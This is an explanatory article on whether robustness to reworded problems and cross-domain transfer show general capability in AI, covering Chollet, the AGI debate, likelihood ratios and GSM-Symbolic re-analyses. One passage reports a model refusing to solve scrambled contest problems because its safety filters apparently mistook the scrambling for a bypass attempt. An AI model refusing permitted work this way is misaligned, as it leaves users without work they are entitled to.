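# Robustness and cross-domain transfer as evidence of general capability in AI

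## What are robustness and transfer, and why are they taken as signs of general capability?

AI researchers measure robustness and cross-domain transfer to learn how far a system's abilities extend. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when a task or its setting changes but the ability needed stays the same. Cross-domain transfer is a change in performance in one domain that comes from training in another. Many people take either one as a sign of general capability, which is competence across many kinds of task, including ones for which nobody prepared the system. Most of the current debate is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large bodies of text by predicting the next word, and their developers then train them further to hold conversations, write code and work through problems.

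School arithmetic can illustrate robustness. If Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, he has 190. If Oliver becomes Amina, the kiwis become plums, and 44 and 58 become 30 and 41, the answer changes to 131 but the method stays the same, so a model that solved the first problem should be able to solve the second. Stronger models usually can. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a trial of four models on 4,473 tests made from 100 grade-school problems. All four lost accuracy in some cases, but the stronger ones handled edits that kept the meaning well.

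As an example of transfer, suppose a developer takes a model that is mediocre at both mathematics and programming and trains it further on mathematics alone. Afterwards, it also writes more programs that work. The extra training included no code, so it must have changed something that is useful in both subjects.

### The terms

A task is a kind of problem with a standard of success, such as solving arithmetic word problems. A capability is what lets a system succeed at a task across its instances, including those a tester didn't pick. The training distribution is the range of examples a system was trained on and how often each kind appeared.

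A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change to a test item or its setting. A meaning-preserving edit leaves the method of solution unchanged, as in the example of Amina and her plums. Changing the numbers also counts, as long as the same steps lead to the new answer. A meaning-altering edit makes the old solution wrong. For example, if an edit has Oliver give away Saturday's kiwis, a model that still adds them in has failed, even if its behaviour looks steady.

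Testers often express robustness as a relative loss, 100(C − P)/C, where C is the score on the original items and P the score on the perturbed ones. *AgentPerturb* (2026) applies this measure to agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. On one benchmark, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unperturbed tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much under perturbation. An ordinary score therefore does not fully reflect differences in robustness, although the size of this gap is uncertain because the sample had only 25 tasks.

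Transfer is near when the new task shares much with the trained one and far when it shares little, though there is no agreed line between the two. Transfer from algebra to geometry is near, while transfer from algebra to contract law is far. Transfer from mathematics to coding falls somewhere in between, since both fields involve careful formal steps and have answers that a machine can check.

Most of the AI literature uses the term "robustness", and "deformation resistance" is not an established technical term. The closest established usage is in research on images. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero and colleagues, 2021) examines how image classifiers respond to diffeomorphisms, smooth warpings that stretch an image without tearing it. Accuracy did not correlate strongly with stability under warping alone, but it did with R, the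 ratio of a network's sensitivity to smooth warping to its sensitivity to generic changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, test error across 15 network designs was roughly 0.2√R. The same caution applies to text, since a system that gives the same output for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Robustness is therefore informative only in a system that also responds to the changes that matter.

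### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the fullest explanation of why either property should point to general capability. He distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills, and his main example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders learned by making it carried over to anything except similar board games. Skill at chess is much stronger evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. A program may lack that ability, because its engineers can supply the skill directly.

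According to Chollet, developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it more generally capable, either by building in knowledge of the task or by adding training data. He imagines a table that stores situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but its skill would not extend beyond that game. His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

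Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. If two systems reach the same score, the more intelligent is the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less experience, and faced tasks less like any it had met before. This makes intelligence a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks.

Chollet also orders generalisation by level. At the bottom is a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every position. It does not generalise at all, because it never meets a position it has not already covered. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a familiar distribution, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of activity, including situations that the makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk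 into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet credited only living things with extreme generalisation, and placed the deep-learning systems of the day at the local level. The scale is still useful, but that judgement predates ChatGPT and its successors and does not apply to them.

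He also distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developers as well. This matters for every test of novelty, because developers who knew about a task may have prepared for it, in which case a good result reflects their foresight as well as the system's ability.

Robustness and transfer both follow from this picture. An ability that works on unfamiliar problems cannot depend on particular names, wording or layout, because these will differ in new problems. An ability to acquire skills can be used in more than one subject, so training that strengthens it in one should improve performance in others. But training may add only knowledge specific to its subject, so a lack of transfer does not show a lack of general ability. For example, a gifted student who spends a month on Portuguese irregular verbs will not get better at chess.

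Chollet uses "robustness" as another name for local generalisation, with tolerance of anticipated perturbations as his example. On his scale, a model that still solves a word problem when the names are changed may be showing only the lowest kind of generalisation. Passing a test of robustness or transfer is also uncertain evidence of general capability, because a model may pass for other reasons. It may have seen the test items or used a shortcut that happens to work. Its training may have covered everything on the test, or may only have brought out an ability the model already had.

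### Whether current systems already qualify

People who accept most of this still disagree about today's models, partly because they define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes two of the competing definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Morris and colleagues grade systems separately on depth (how well they do a task) and breadth (how many tasks they do).

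In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they look for breadth across domains and depth within them. They arrange the evidence in three ascending tiers: ordinary conversation, of the sort Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that frontier models meet the first two and that few humans meet the third. They do not require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of working. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they want machines judged the way we judge other people, by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.

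Chen and his co-authors disagree with Chollet most sharply over learning. Children learn from far fewer examples than language models do, and Chollet considers this close to the central issue. Chen and his co-authors answer, in a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, that a chess master who needed ten years is as good a player as one who needed a single year. That is right about chess, but it doesn't settle how the two players would do at a game neither has seen. To predict that, one would mostly want to know how quickly each learns.

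Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus soon replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the comment changes the meaning of "AGI". They argue that the term originally stood for robust, flexible competence and transfer to novel situations, and that success on well-known tests is not sufficient evidence of that. They recall an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with new photographs. The pigeons generalised, but no one credits them with flexible reasoning for it. The post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly faults the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing.

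Other critics deny that behaviour could settle the matter. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, describes a look-up table that holds a good reply to anything one could type. It would pass every typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin grants that no one could build such a table, but the example shows that how a system arrives at its answers is relevant evidence. The table would also lack general capability, since someone prepared every entry in advance. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and holds that statistical text prediction, the known mechanism of a language model, fully explains what the model does, so there is no need to credit it with intelligence. This seems too strong, because every working system, including a brain, has some mechanism that accounts for its behaviour. Claims about capability are also meant to predict which problems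 a model will solve, and knowing that it predicts text is not enough to do that.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI systems that do excellent work on some problems and then fail on others that look much the same to a person. Skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in humans, but she argues that it does not in AI. One of her examples is a problem about counting kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. Models did markedly worse on problems altered in this way. If Mitchell is right about the general pattern, testing a model on a few tasks, or a few rewordings, would reveal little about how it handles similar ones. How far the newest models still show the pattern has to be determined by testing, and the Apple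 experiments used models that developers have since replaced.

A third group would drop the word "intelligence". *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) identifies three assumptions behind intelligence testing. These are that we want systems that do many things (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters (stability), and that a real inner trait produces the performance (realism). The paper keeps only generality. Let f(t) be a model's success at task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Q be the distribution of tasks it may face. The model's generality is then its average f(t) over tasks drawn from Q, a formula that includes no inner trait.

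An average can hide a lot, so Dhar and colleagues add a second quantity. They plot average success ψ(h) against difficulty h and compute the spread of the curve, S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h)dh, where h̄ is the mean difficulty weighted by success. Their measure of generality is 1/S. It is higher for a model that succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly, and lower for one whose successes are scattered. But it makes sense only for comparing models with about the same overall success. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing above, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing above. The second can do everything the first can and more, yet its 1/S is one-eighth as large.

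The larger difficulty is choosing Q, which means deciding which tasks belong in it and how often each occurs. A model can look very general if Q resembles its training distribution. Even so, the proposal clarifies the disagreement over what generality is. Realists take robustness and transfer to be signs of a trait that underlies the scores, while Dhar and colleagues hold that there is no such trait and that generality is just reliable performance across many tasks.

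### Necessary or sufficient?

People who treat robustness and transfer as signs of general capability often conflate two claims. The first is that both are necessary, so a system that lacks either is not generally capable. The second is that together they are sufficient, so any system that has both is generally capable. Either claim could be true without the other, and different evidence is relevant to each.

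Some definitions of general capability make robustness a requirement. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) proposes that general intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep those abilities together under perturbation. On that view a fragile system fails by definition, and experiments can only show which systems are fragile. If general capability instead means competence across a wide range of tasks, whether it requires robustness is an empirical question, and the claim that performance must survive every harmless change or reversal of a task looks false. People fall for optical illusions, and no one thinks this disqualifies them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses a similar failure in image classifiers, which can name the wrong object when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Critics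 took these failures as proof that the classifier had understood nothing. Chollet gives a stronger example. People are remarkably good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. So general capability requires at most robustness across a wide range of changes, and transfer at least where the trained skill is relevant.

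Robustness on one task is not enough to show general capability. A pocket calculator is equally accurate with different pairs of numbers, but it can only do arithmetic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify conclusions about other types. Inferring general capability therefore requires more than robustness on one task or transfer between two subjects. If training a model on mathematics improves its coding, that shows a link between two formal disciplines, but extending the conclusion to medicine or law requires separate evidence.

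## How much should a success or a failure count as evidence?

How strongly a test result supports general capability depends on what else could have produced it. When a language model scores 90% on a set of arithmetic problems, at least five explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations about its next test.

### Five explanations of a good score

People usually attribute a model's success on a test to general capability. The least flattering alternative is recall, where the model saw the test items or close copies of them in training and is repeating the answers.

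A model may also have learned rules that work only on inputs like those in a narrow training distribution. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with Maha, a walker who might be following a rule about turning right. She does well until someone blocks a turn or she has to walk in another city. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) explains that a language model tested on whether one sentence follows from another may similarly learn to answer "yes" because the two sentences share words, and then drop to chance when testers remove that pattern.

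Coverage is harder to rule out. On this explanation, the model looks general because its training data included examples of every kind of task on the test, though not necessarily the test items themselves. It learned each kind of task from those examples and would struggle with a kind that its data left out.

Elicitation is one explanation for why a model improves after extra training, in which the training made the model use an ability it already had and added no new one. That ability may have been general or narrow, so elicitation is compatible with general capability. One check is Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the model occasionally solved the same problems before the extra training, the training probably just made it more reliable.

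A real model may fit several of these descriptions, for example by reciting some answers and working out others. Taken separately, the descriptions predict the following.

| Explanation | Meaning-preserving edits | Meaning-altering edits | Rare variants of the task | Training transfer to a domain with no shared material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Little loss | New, correct answers | Little loss unless the variant is harder | Gains where the trained skill is relevant |
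| Recall | Large loss, above all when the numbers change | The old answer comes back | Near-total loss | None |
| Narrow rules | Little loss until an edit removes the cue | The old method continues | Large loss where the shortcut fails | None |
| Coverage | Little loss | Correct answers to familiar kinds of alteration | Loss that grows with rarity | None |
| Elicitation | Depends on how general the earlier ability was | Depends on the earlier ability | Depends on the earlier ability | Gains, mostly on problems the model could already solve sometimes |

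We would expect almost the same results from general capability and from training coverage when a question is edited without changing its meaning, so robustness to rewording is weak evidence of generality. Rare variants of a task distinguish the two explanations better, as long as they are not also harder. For example, adding hours on an eleven-hour clock takes no more skill than on a twelve-hour clock, but far fewer texts contain examples of it. Rare variants are hard to identify because outsiders seldom know what data a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers train models on data they control.

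### Weighing a pass and a failure

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if explanation A is true, divided by its probability if explanation B is true:

LR = P(result | A) / P(result | B)

The updated odds on A against B should be the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

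Suppose a system passes a rewording test 95% of the time if it is generally capable, 85% if its training data broadly covers the task, and 20% if it is reciting memorised answers. These figures are invented. A pass then favours general capability over recall by 95/20, or 4.75 to 1, but over coverage by only 95/85, or about 1.1 to 1, so it barely helps to distinguish general capability from coverage. Someone who began by thinking the three explanations equally likely, and the only ones possible, should now put general capability at 47.5%, coverage at 42.5% and recall at 10%.

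The same figures give failure rates of 5% for general capability, 15% for coverage and 80% for recall. A failure therefore favours recall over general capability by 16 to 1, and coverage over general capability by 3 to 1. The same person should now put recall at 80%, coverage at 15% and general capability at 5%. In this example a failure changes these probabilities much more than a pass does, because a pass was likely under two of the three explanations. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that a general system fails only 5% of the time, and much of the dispute over failures is about that number.

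A test of rare variants can distinguish general capability from broad coverage better than the rewording test does. If a general system passes it 80% of the time and a broadly covered one 40% (these figures are also invented), a pass favours general capability by 2 to 1. That is still modest evidence, but it is about as strong as six independent passes on the rewording test.

The ratios from separate tests can be multiplied only if the tests are independent, meaning that, given either explanation, passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. Benchmarks such as GSM-Symbolic generate many variants of each school arithmetic problem, and these are not independent because they share a method and often a history in the training data. If a model passed twenty variants of one problem and each pass counted in full, the ratio for general capability over recall would be 4.75 to the twentieth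 power, or about 34 trillion to 1, which nobody should believe. A model that saw many versions of the kiwi problem, and can recite the solution with new numbers filled in, will pass all twenty for the same reason that it passes one, so in that extreme case twenty passes are no more evidence than one.

Most real cases lie in between. For estimating a pass rate, n results with an average correlation of ρ are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, twenty variants of one problem are worth about two independent problems. A tester limited to twenty questions will therefore usually learn more about a model's range from twenty different problems than from twenty versions of one.

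### The robustness strategy

Critics of AI often argue from failures, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the form of the argument in order to criticise it. They call it the robustness strategy. Their own subject is whether language models have mental states, but the argument applies equally to capability. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If a model has capability C, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which C is sufficient.
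2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should lower our confidence that the model has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Their example is a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may reasonably suspect that the student cheated or memorised questions the tutor had used before.

The conclusion that confidence should fall is usually right, but it leaves open how far. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure counts for little if something other than a lack of C explains it equally well. Suppose the rewording in the earlier example turned out to have introduced an ambiguity that would make even a general system fail 60% of the time. The failure would then favour recall by 80/60, or about 1.3 to 1, instead of 16 to 1.

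The first premise is also doubtful as stated, because hardly any task requires just one capability. An arithmetic test in French, for example, also requires knowing French. Following Noam Chomsky, psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily accept that language models can succeed without competence, but almost never consider that they might fail despite having it.

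A competent model can fail a test for several reasons. Sometimes the test requires an extra skill. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked which sentence was better English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model cannot answer in the required format but may still assign a higher probability to the right answer. A model may also fail a hard problem because it must answer at once, without the extra computation that writing out intermediate steps would allow. Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. In experiments on a simple form of arithmetic, networks had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems.

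Comparisons with people can mislead for the same reasons. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had none. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

### What letter counting shows

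In 2024 many language models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", giving two instead of three. Grzankowski and colleagues use this as an example of a failure with an innocent explanation, and compare it to a limit of perception rather than of thought. Software cuts text into chunks called tokens before a model processes it, so "strawberry" might arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model has no direct access to the letters.

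That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), the study they cite for the example, tested eight models on 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, miscounted letters in 17% of the words. Its errors correlated at 0.50 with the number of repeated letters in a word, but at only 0.19 with the number of tokens. Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization was not the fundamental problem.

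Xu and Ma (2024) tested this explanation in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. If tokens were to blame, models should do noticeably better when they receive a word as separate characters, but they did no better. Reasoning before answering did help. GPT-4o scored 82.4% without it when counting a given letter in 500 words, and with it got all the counting tasks right. So GPT-4o could do the task, as Grzankowski and colleagues supposed, but the main obstacle was apparently having to answer at once.

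Tokenization may still play some part. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found only a weak relation between tokens and counting errors, but models were worse at locating a letter when it was in a longer token. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026), adding spelling information to a small model's tokens raised its accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, which is still a poor score. Tokenization doesn't make counting impossible, because a model could in principle store the number of r's in each token and add them up (*Understanding LLM Failures*, 2026).

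Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied the internals of open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models scored close to chance at counting letters, but their early and middle layers contained information about the letters. A few components in later layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. This suppression resembles the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Extending the finding to much larger models, or to ones that reason at length before answering, would be risky.

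### Human errors and strange intelligence

Grzankowski and colleagues also point to systematic errors in people. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone. Psychologists take this as a sign that people use rough rules in some contexts, and nobody concludes that people can't judge such probabilities. In the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's.

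Language models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash and his injured son needs an operation, but the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the story is changed so that the mother dies instead. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

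The comparison shows that such an error is compatible with an ability to reason, but the error is still informative. Someone who answers "two" has failed to check the name, and a model that names the dead mother as the surgeon has failed to use the one fact that mattered. If a model did this with most altered riddles, it would be fair to conclude that it cannot be relied on to notice alterations, however often people make the same mistake. How often an error occurs, and across how many kinds of task, matters more than whether humans have made a similar one.

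Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more broadly for caution. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are so many kinds of both, and no principled way to weight them, they reject the idea that every mind can be placed on a single scale. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and "strange" when it combines abilities and failings in patterns we are not used to. They expect AI to be strange because it has a different architecture and did not evolve to meet the needs of a living body.

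A mistake that no human would make shows that a system has a blind spot. It could show that the system is far less intelligent than us only if intelligence lay on a single scale. For instance, experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggest that a classifier fooled by slightly altered images is responding consistently to features that people cannot see. The same reasoning applies to IQ tests, since a high score may go together with other abilities in humans but not in a machine.

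This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a system because of one bizarre error, or calls it generally intelligent because of one excellent score. It is less useful for defending a system that fails often. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, generality is the range of goals a system can achieve, so every kind of task it cannot do makes it somewhat less general, even when there is a good explanation for the failure.

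### Keeping the claim testable

A sceptic can object that these defences are too easy. They let someone count every pass as evidence that a model is capable and excuse every failure by saying that the format was unfair, the model had no time to think, or its intelligence is strange. If no result can count against the claim that a model is capable, the claim doesn't predict how the model will perform.

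The likelihood ratio makes this objection more precise. If failures on a test are treated as uninformative, successes on it become uninformative too. In the invented example, a general system failed the rewording test 5% of the time and a broadly covered one 15%. Suppose a defender of general capability says that a general system could easily fail 15% of the time too, for reasons unrelated to its competence. A failure then no longer favours coverage, but a pass no longer favours general capability either, because both systems now pass 85% of the time.

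Sceptics can make the same mistake. If they attribute every success to unspecified training data, or explain everything a model does as text prediction, no result could count against them. By contrast, Grzankowski and colleagues point out that someone who says a model can keep track of what other people believe is at least predicting that it will succeed on further tasks that require this ability.

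Both sides would do better to say in advance which tasks a capability covers. This is difficult because it is often unclear which features belong to a capacity and which merely accompany it in humans. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. For example, one could define arithmetic ability to include or exclude ignoring irrelevant remarks in the question. Either definition is defensible, provided one chooses it before seeing the score.

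*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) proposes a method in which the tester names a competence, writes a program that generates problems of any size requiring it, and states what counts as passing. The model passes a problem only if it correctly answers every one of a set of equivalent versions, and it has the competence only if it passes every problem the program can generate. One clear failure would therefore show that the model lacks the competence, though no finite test could confirm that it passes every problem.

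In their example, the model reads a shuffled list of statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version rewrites the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them again. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs.

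This design can also test whether models fail because they have to answer at once. If so, they should improve when they can reason first. On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original questions rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort, and it did nearly as well on the rewritten ones. In a separate test with 2,048 people, high effort gave 94.0% on the originals but only 65.0% on the rewritten versions. Lack of time to reason is therefore a good explanation of the earlier failures, but not of the failures at high effort in the longer test. Jiang and Zhai also presented the problems differently in that test, so length may not be the only cause. Even the successes may not show reasoning, because one statement about a person at the end of the line can reveal the answer without any chain of reasoning.

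Another way to check an excuse for a failure is to look inside the model, as Datta and colleagues did. Millière and Rathkopf recommend this, but warn that the information researchers find in a network may contribute little to its behavior. Such internal evidence is more convincing when removing the supposed obstacle also improves the model's answers.

Jiang and Zhai's condition is too strict as a definition of competence, since no person would order a thousand names without a mistake. A condition that allows a stated error rate would be more reasonable. For example, one might claim that a model will order up to 100 people correctly at least 95% of the time in either wording. An afternoon of testing could refute that claim. A claim of general capability would need many such predictions, about tasks that have little in common.

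## Do models keep their performance when a problem is reworded?

In 2024, researchers at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh built a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic to test whether models can still solve school arithmetic problems after the names and numbers change. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled each template in 50 ways, producing 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals.

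Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 language models on variants of questions from GSM8K, a set of math problems, and most did worse than on the originals. Microsoft's small Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Because GSM8K was public, the models could have been trained on its questions, which would make the originals easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that the models of the time lacked genuine logical reasoning.

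### A second look at GSM-Symbolic

A model that would get half of all questions of a given type right will often score anywhere between 40% and 60% on a set of 100, so a drop of five points may be luck. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, argued that the original conclusion was based on drops that could have been luck, and repeated the experiment with 20 of the 25 models.

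Since the 50 variants of a question are not independent of one another, Długosz and her co-authors fitted a mixed-effects model. This is a regression that gives every template its own level of difficulty, and then estimates how much the odds of a right answer change when a question is a variant:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + u

Here p is the probability of a right answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u adjusts for how hard the template is. If b is zero, variants are no harder than originals. They estimated b 2,000 times for each model, each time with a new random draw of templates, to see how much the result depended on which questions were in the set.

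Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. But the drop was statistically significant in only eight. Twenty tests at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

This does not show that the other models were unaffected. If the variants were no harder than the originals, it would be a strange coincidence for 19 of 20 models to score lower on them. But every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be a little easier than their variants, all the models' scores would drop together.

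There is some evidence that the original questions were easier, because the variants contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets and found a clear shift toward larger numbers. The share of numbers at or below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower among the variants. To measure the effect on each model, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question and included the total in the regression. The total is about 3.4 for Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis and 3.1 for Amina's 30 and 41 plums. In four of the eight affected models, higher totals went with more wrong answers. With the totals included, the drop remained significant in four models and lost significance in the other four.

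But a drop can remain even when it is no longer statistically significant. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the odds of a right answer on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it, which is nearly the same estimate with a little more uncertainty. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so the larger numbers seem to account for a good part of the drop. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning mistakes. That seems fair, but a model that plans a solution correctly and then gets the sum wrong because the numbers are larger is still less robust than its score on the originals suggests.

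Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight affected models in other formats. In the usual format, each question follows eight worked examples whose solutions begin "Let's think step by step". The researchers rewrote those solutions in plainer prose, in prose under fixed headings, and as two styles of short Python program. In five of the eight models, none of the new formats produced a significant drop. Phi-2's performance still dropped in both prose formats, but not when it wrote programs and a computer did the calculation, which points to weak arithmetic.

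The gap between a model's scores on the original questions and on the variants can close because the model improves on the variants or because it gets worse on the originals. Switching from the usual format to fixed headings raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants, and from 69.0% to 72.0% on the originals. Switching to plainer prose lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score from 87.0% to 73.0% on the originals, and from 79.4% to 72.8% on the variants. We would expect the larger drop on the originals if the model had partly memorised those questions in their usual format, although the new format may simply have suited it badly.

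The re-evaluation covers only open-weight models (ones whose developers publish the trained parameters) with at most 27 billion parameters, so it leaves out the four OpenAI models in the original study. It also leaves out the variants with an added clause, such as the remark about small kiwis, on which the original study found much larger losses, of up to 65%. It therefore weakens the case that models in general could not reason, but it doesn't establish that they were robust.

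*Alice in Wonderland*, by Marianna Nezhurina, Jenia Jitsev and their co-authors, is another well-known test from the same period, built on one short puzzle. Models were told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Many leading models of 2024 often got this wrong, and their success rates varied widely when only the numbers changed. The numbers are tiny, so hard arithmetic is not a plausible explanation. The variation is good evidence that those models had no dependable method for this puzzle, but it is only weak evidence about how they handled others.

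### Newer models and harsher edits

Current models do so well on school arithmetic that testers have moved to harder problems or heavier changes to the text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils, and disguised them in 13 ways, such as by spelling every word backwards, alternating the letters of two different problems, or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid. They told the model the rule when a disguise needed explaining, and the model had to recover the original problem before solving it.

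The average drop was about 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models did far worse, with average drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambling as an attempt to bypass its restrictions.

The edits leave the mathematics unchanged but can make the task harder, because decoding the text can itself be difficult. The paper nevertheless describes them as leaving the difficulty of the problem unchanged. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked along the columns. Since the mathematics was the same, the difference must come from the decoding. Output was also limited to 32,000 tokens, and an answer that ran out of room counted as wrong.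 When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so that result doesn't show whether it could have done the mathematics.

GPT-5.4's small drop in performance shows that it can recover a problem from badly scrambled text, but this is weaker evidence against recall than a high score on questions with new numbers would be. Once a model has decoded the text, it has the original contest problem word for word, so it could still reproduce the answer if it had memorised it in training.

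Ordinary typing errors harmed GPT-5.4 more. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten by hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the text without damaging any words. On GSM8K, the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swaps, but scored 84.0% with fillers. They tested GPT-5.4 on 100 items from each of four benchmarks. With wrong keys, its average fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without step-by-step reasoning, and further, from 90.5% to 75.8%, with reasoning set to high.

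Surprisingly, reasoning makes matters worse, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few questions. A score of 73% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

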